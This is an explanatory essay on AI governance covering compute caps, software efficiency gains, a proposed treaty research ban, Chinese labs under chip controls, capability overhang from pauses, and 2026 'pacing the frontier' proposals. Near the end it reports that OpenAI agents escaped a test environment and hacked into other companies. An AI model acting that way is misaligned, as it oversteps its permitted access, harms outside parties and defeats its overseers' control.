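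The table probably exaggerates how soon one gaming card would be enough, because training also takes a lot of memory. But gaming cards keep getting faster, and a hobbyist can connect several.

A fixed schedule of cuts also can't keep up with sudden discoveries. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2. If a similar discovery came on top of ordinary progress, an agency that cut its cap by 37.5% a year would need more than four extra years of cuts to offset it. The agency would first have to learn of the discovery, which a company might keep secret. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

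### Better software also helps the largest developers

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that small developers do not necessarily catch up when training becomes cheaper. They distinguish two effects, adapted from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The performance effect is that anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

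Suppose a large company can use 10²⁶ FLOP and a small group 10²². If training becomes ten times as efficient, they can train models that would previously have needed 10²⁷ and 10²³. The small group can build models it couldn't build before, but the company still has 10,000 times as much compute. The company may even extend its lead by buying more chips and keeping its best methods secret. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large developers to be the first to discover most dangerous capabilities. Governments could watch those few companies and use the time before others catch up to prepare defences.

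A lead doesn't always provide a defence, however. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker model. Leaders can also lose their advantage when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more computing adds little and small developers can match large ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

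The performance effect is a good defence of export controls, because their main purpose is to keep one country ahead of another. If both countries get the same new algorithms, the one with more chips keeps its advantage. But the draft treaty is meant to stop anyone reaching a dangerous level of capability. A secret project that reached that level would be dangerous even if others had far more chips, and under the treaty nobody could legally have trained a stronger model to defend against it.

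### How much time a cap buys

A cap that slowly loosens still delays dangerous models. If a model needs *k* times as much computing as the cap allows, and software keeps improving at the same rate, then

delay = ln(*k*) / ln(*a*)

For a model that needs 100 times the permitted computing, the delay is 9.8 years if better software cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1.6 each year, and 4.5 years if the factor is 2.8. The delay would be longer if being unable to run large experiments slowed researchers down, and shorter if AI agents sped up their work. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to take effect before AI can automate AI research, partly because automated research could improve algorithms enough to make up for the limits on hardware.

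The cap may also hold longer because some algorithms save more at larger scales. In the illustrative formula from the section on training, a new algorithm is 500 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 158 times at 10²⁴ and 50 times at 10²². Capping everyone at 10²⁴ would therefore reduce the algorithm's benefit as well as the amount of computing. This is a good reason to doubt the factor of 2.8, which Ho and colleagues based on a period when training runs were growing quickly. It is a weaker reason to doubt the factor of 1.6, which comes from small models and already leaves out most of the effect.

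Researchers might also need large machines to discover the best algorithms, or at least to check that they work. Muon is a partial counterexample. It came from the speedrun, but the companies that later adopted it had large machines to test it on.

### Should a treaty restrict research too?

The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list, and governments would look for secret research by interviewing scientists and encouraging whistleblowers. The treaty could allow exceptions for work such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology.

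Their main argument for banning research is that, without a ban, the cap on computing would have to keep falling as software improves, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. They also worry about sudden discoveries and about new kinds of AI that need far less computing than neural networks do. They think a ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

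The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that such a ban would be hard to enforce. Its entrants use eight H100s, half the number the treaty would leave unmonitored, so they could have done all of this work without inspectors noticing. The newcomer who revived the contest had little experience, which suggests that more people could contribute than Scher and colleagues assume. AI agents may further reduce the experience needed, although most of the best ones run in data centres that inspectors could watch.

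A ban would also hold back harmless models, because the methods that make dangerous models cheaper to train do the same for harmless ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, and they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They argue that the danger justifies the restriction in this case, so whether to accept the ban depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

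Even an imperfectly enforced ban could make a cap last much longer. If it reduced the annual factor for software progress from 1.6 to 1.2, the cap would loosen by a factor of 6 in ten years instead of 110. A ban on publishing new methods might achieve part of this reduction, since published ideas contributed far more to the speedrun than the entrants' own inventions did. However, researchers could still use everything already public.

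### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Chinese companies have had limited access to the best chips, and some have become very efficient. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, has 750 billion weights. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If so, it needs 2.7 to 4 times fewer weights, but this doesn't show how much less computing it took to train.

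These companies relied on hardware as well as software. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, reports that, according to the US government, Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that the company wanted more of them for a significantly larger model. Efficiency gains had evidently not removed its need for better hardware. Chinese chips are improving too. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that Huawei moved up the launch of its next AI chips by several quarters.

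Chinese developers also trained their models on the output of American ones. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that the practice could undercut the chip controls. Because American companies' chips did part of the work, the efficiency of Chinese laboratories overstates what they could have achieved with their own chips and software.

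By late November 2026, both kinds of help were under threat. *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, in The Information, describes a simultaneous clampdown by the US government and American AI companies. The Business Times reports that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November. Better safeguards against distillation helped delay it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

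Moonshot's estimate roughly indicates how much its progress depends on chips. Suppose every major release needs the same percentage increase in computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If the company's chip supply stopped growing while its software kept improving at the same rate, the time between releases would double only if chips and software had contributed equally to past increases. The calculation is crude because Moonshot would also lose capacity it already uses, might replace some of it with Chinese chips, and would have fewer machines for improving its software. The estimate is also a forecast from unnamed sources. Moonshot's releases in 2027 will be a better test, provided the United States enforces the rule and American companies keep blocking distillation.

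## Does a pause store up a sudden jump in capability?

A compute cap has no planned end, but some proposals would stop AI development only temporarily. One objection is that such a pause could make later progress more dangerous. If governments forbid larger training runs while companies keep buying chips, the companies could catch up on several years of growth as soon as the ban ends.

### From late software to a pause

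The idea of overhang is older than any serious proposal to pause AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a popular prediction that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI within a few decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises what Shulman and Sandberg thought would happen if the software took much longer to develop than the hardware.

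If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear about when somebody can afford a big enough computer. Its owners will have little computing power left for extra copies, so they can expand only as fast as they get more hardware. If software is the obstacle, computing will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas, so they will be able to run many copies at once when they succeed. If the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives ten years late, the money that would have paid for one copy will pay for 32.

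Salamon (2011) similarly suggested that if the software came late, there might already be enough hardware to run it far faster than a human mind. Muehlhauser and Salamon called this surplus of hardware a "computing overhang" in 2012, and Nick Bostrom discussed it in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Home computers of the 1990s had such a surplus for chess, but programmers used it up gradually.

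In the newer version of the argument, a ban holds AI back instead of a missing idea. It has four premises:

1. The hardware available for training keeps growing during the pause.
2. Software waits, so the best models stay about as capable as they were.
3. The ban ends quickly and completely.
4. Developers then use all the new hardware, and capability leaps.

The second premise now means something different. In 2010, software was held up because nobody knew how to write it. During a pause, researchers may know exactly what to do and lack only permission to try it at full scale, so new methods can accumulate along with the chips.

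The objection also holds only if a sudden jump is worse than the same rise spread over several years. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives two reasons why it might be. Safety researchers would have less time to work with the most advanced models, and society would have less time to get used to each level of capability before the next.

### Three kinds of pause

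Whether there is a leap depends on what governments stop. A simple measure of the largest possible training run is

effective computing = hardware × software efficiency

Suppose the hardware available for one run grows by a factor of 2.5 per year, an assumption chosen for round numbers, and software efficiency by 1.6, the rate for small language models. Effective computing then grows by a factor of 4 per year. Starting from 1, it reaches 4³ = 64 after three years without a pause. A three-year pause would change this as follows:

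| What stops | Best model at the end of the pause | Possible after release | Jump | Delay compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 1 | 64 | 64-fold | None |
| Chip production only | 4.1 | 4.1 | None | 2 years |
| Both, with small-scale software research continuing | 1 | 4.1 | 4.1-fold | 2 years |
| Both, and software research too | 1 | 1 | None | 3 years |

If only large runs stop, hardware grows 15.6-fold and software efficiency 4.1-fold during the pause. Developers can then make three years' worth of progress in one run and catch up to where they would have been without the pause. On these assumptions, a pause never makes models more capable on a given date than they would otherwise have been.

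If only chip production stops, developers use each software improvement as it arrives, so no unused improvements build up to cause a jump. They end up a factor of 15.6 behind the path without a pause. At a factor of 4 per year, that gap takes about 2 years to make up (ln(15.6) / ln(4)). Growth speeds up again after the pause ends, but only as fast as factories can produce new chips. It might briefly exceed the old rate if engineers kept designing better chips during the pause.

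If large runs stop as well as chip production, the best model stays at 1 for the whole three years and then jumps 4.1-fold at the end, about as much as it would grow in an ordinary year.

These figures measure computing, and a 64-fold increase doesn't make a model 64 times as capable. A very large training run also takes months, and methods that researchers have tested only on small models may not work at first. The jump would therefore be less sudden than the table suggests.

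### Would software and chips keep improving?

Software would almost certainly keep improving during a ban on large runs. The NanoGPT speedrun needs only eight chips, so its entrants could carry on as before. But researchers would find it harder to discover or test methods that work only at large scale. If this halved the rate of software progress on a logarithmic scale, the jump after three years would be 32-fold and developers would end up half a year behind. If software made no progress at all, the jump would be 15.6-fold and the delay one year. The original overhang argument depended on slow software progress, but the objection to a pause is strongest when software keeps improving during it.

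Companies would also improve their existing models during the pause, for example with better tools or further training below the legal limit. That would use up part of the overhang early. If the best model reached an equivalent of 4 before the pause ended, the jump to 64 would be only 16-fold.

AI agents could weaken a halt in chip production more than a halt in training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated research could speed up software progress enough to overcome diminishing returns. Suppose agents raised the annual gain from software from 1.6-fold to 4-fold. In three years, effective computing would then grow 64-fold without new chips and 1,000-fold with them. A three-year halt in chip production would still slow progress, but the delay would shrink from 2 years to 1.2.

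The premise about hardware is more doubtful. AI Impacts points out that AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs, so a ban on large runs would probably slow the development of both. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy argues that a pause would probably destroy investment momentum and cause an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement of chips in general.

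If hardware grew by a factor of 1.5 per year during the pause instead of 2.5, the jump would be 14-fold rather than 64-fold, and developers would end up 1.1 years behind. A pause that ruined the market for AI chips cannot also leave behind a huge surplus of them, so the harder critics press one of these objections, the weaker the other becomes.

An intermediate outcome seems most likely, because companies would still need chips to serve the users of existing models. Investors would probably keep paying for new data centres during a ban of a few months, but a ban that short would store up little capability. They would be much less willing to pay if they expected the ban to last ten years.

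### Precedents in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for cases in which something outside a technology halted its progress, an important input kept improving, and the technology then caught up. It searched 135 entries in a database of costs and production and 21 case studies, several hundred graphs in all, and concluded that there were no such cases.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They almost returned to the pre-war trend before progress stopped again.

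Progress in optical cables looks even more like an overhang, because it paused and then quickly returned to the trend. But the cause was technical, since the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as new designs replaced old ones, and neither case involved a ban.

Past bans tell us little about what happens when a ban is lifted. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but AI Impacts found no usable figures for production costs before and after, and people drank less once the ban ended than they had before it began. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the ban with strict guidelines in 1975. Some restrictions remained for decades, so researchers never had the sudden freedom that the overhang argument requires. Participants in a forum discussion of AI Impacts' findings,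 *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, considered the US navy between the world wars as another possible case, but the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern, and the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

The result is weaker evidence than a search through hundreds of graphs suggests, because few of the technologies graphed had ever stopped for an outside reason while an important input kept improving. Most of them therefore could not have shown an overhang. The land speed record met those conditions and showed partial catch-up growth. The search gives a better reason to doubt the third premise, since governments rarely lift restrictions completely, and money and skilled people may have moved elsewhere by the time they do.

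### When a pause could backfire

The worst case is a ban on large runs that does not restrict chip factories and ends suddenly. A company could go from a model at 1 to a model at 64 without studying any model in between. A dangerous tendency that would have appeared at 10, in a model that people could still control, might first appear in a far more capable one. If that model could do AI research, the company could also run it on 15.6 times as much hardware as it had when the pause began. Sandberg warned that such a sharp transition would reward whoever moved first and encourage them to compromise on safety.

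Governments might not choose when the pause ends. One country could break the agreement and set off a race between countries that all had large stocks of unused computing power. Safety researchers would have spent the three extra years studying old models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a similar point about proposals to pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to show serious deception or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the risks that came later.

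The best reply is to compare the pause with no pause. In the first row of the table, the world without a pause has the same chips and the same model at 64 on the same date, but people there have already faced the risks of every model up to that point. The pause gives people three more years to prepare. Amodei now thinks extra time would be useful, because current models are capable enough to show much about what can go wrong.

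Governments can also end a pause more gradually. If they let the limit on training runs rise 8-fold per year, instead of removing it, developers would take six years to catch up with a path that grows 4-fold per year. This works only if governments still control training after the pause. Limiting chip production is safer in this respect, because if the agreement collapses, developers would still have to wait for more chips to be made.

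Progress may not be gradual even without a pause. Amodei writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build its successors. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to banning large training runs while chips pile up and then lifting the ban all at once, but a poor objection to pauses in general.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among its signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they were asking the government to prepare for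 a slowdown, not to start one.

The letter therefore doesn't match any of the three kinds of pause, though its tools could support all of them. It is closest to the first kind because it focuses on AI development rather than chip production. If governments used the tools only to limit training, chips would pile up. If they also limited automated research, software would improve more slowly and the jump would be smaller.

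Companies have already tried short halts in training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies in July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safety and security.

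Anthropic's six-week delay is a small version of the first kind of pause. At a factor of 4 per year, six weeks of growth is only 17%, so the possible jump is small. The delay to dangerous capabilities is also small, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of two to three days from a model of AI progress, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

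Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei cites the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first and a belief that companies can build it safely, but does not cite overhang. The plan instead includes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much more capable model help improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

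The waiting period resembles the first kind of pause in that chip production continues, but it is much weaker because training continues too. Only the newest model's use in research is delayed. According to The Straits Times, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If so, even 60 days without any such help would set the company back about 30 days, and under the plan researchers could still use the previous model. Research speeds up when the wait ends, but no large stock of unused chips has built up in the meantime.

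Because the wait applies to each new model, its effects add up:

| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
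| 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland. The two sets of estimates are not independent, because both use models from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for. Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

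Both sets of estimates fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, six generations of models would add only 84 days of delay. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally instead.

Making the wait stricter could bring back the overhang problem. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, considers also blocking the training of the next version, but rejects this partly because it would create an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of better methods that nobody has yet used in training. Another part of Amodei's plan carries the same risk. According to Parekh, it would block the training or deployment of models beyond certain capability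 thresholds until safety and security had improved to match. If that held up training for a year while chips and software kept improving at the rates assumed above, developers could make a 4-fold jump once they met the safety requirements.
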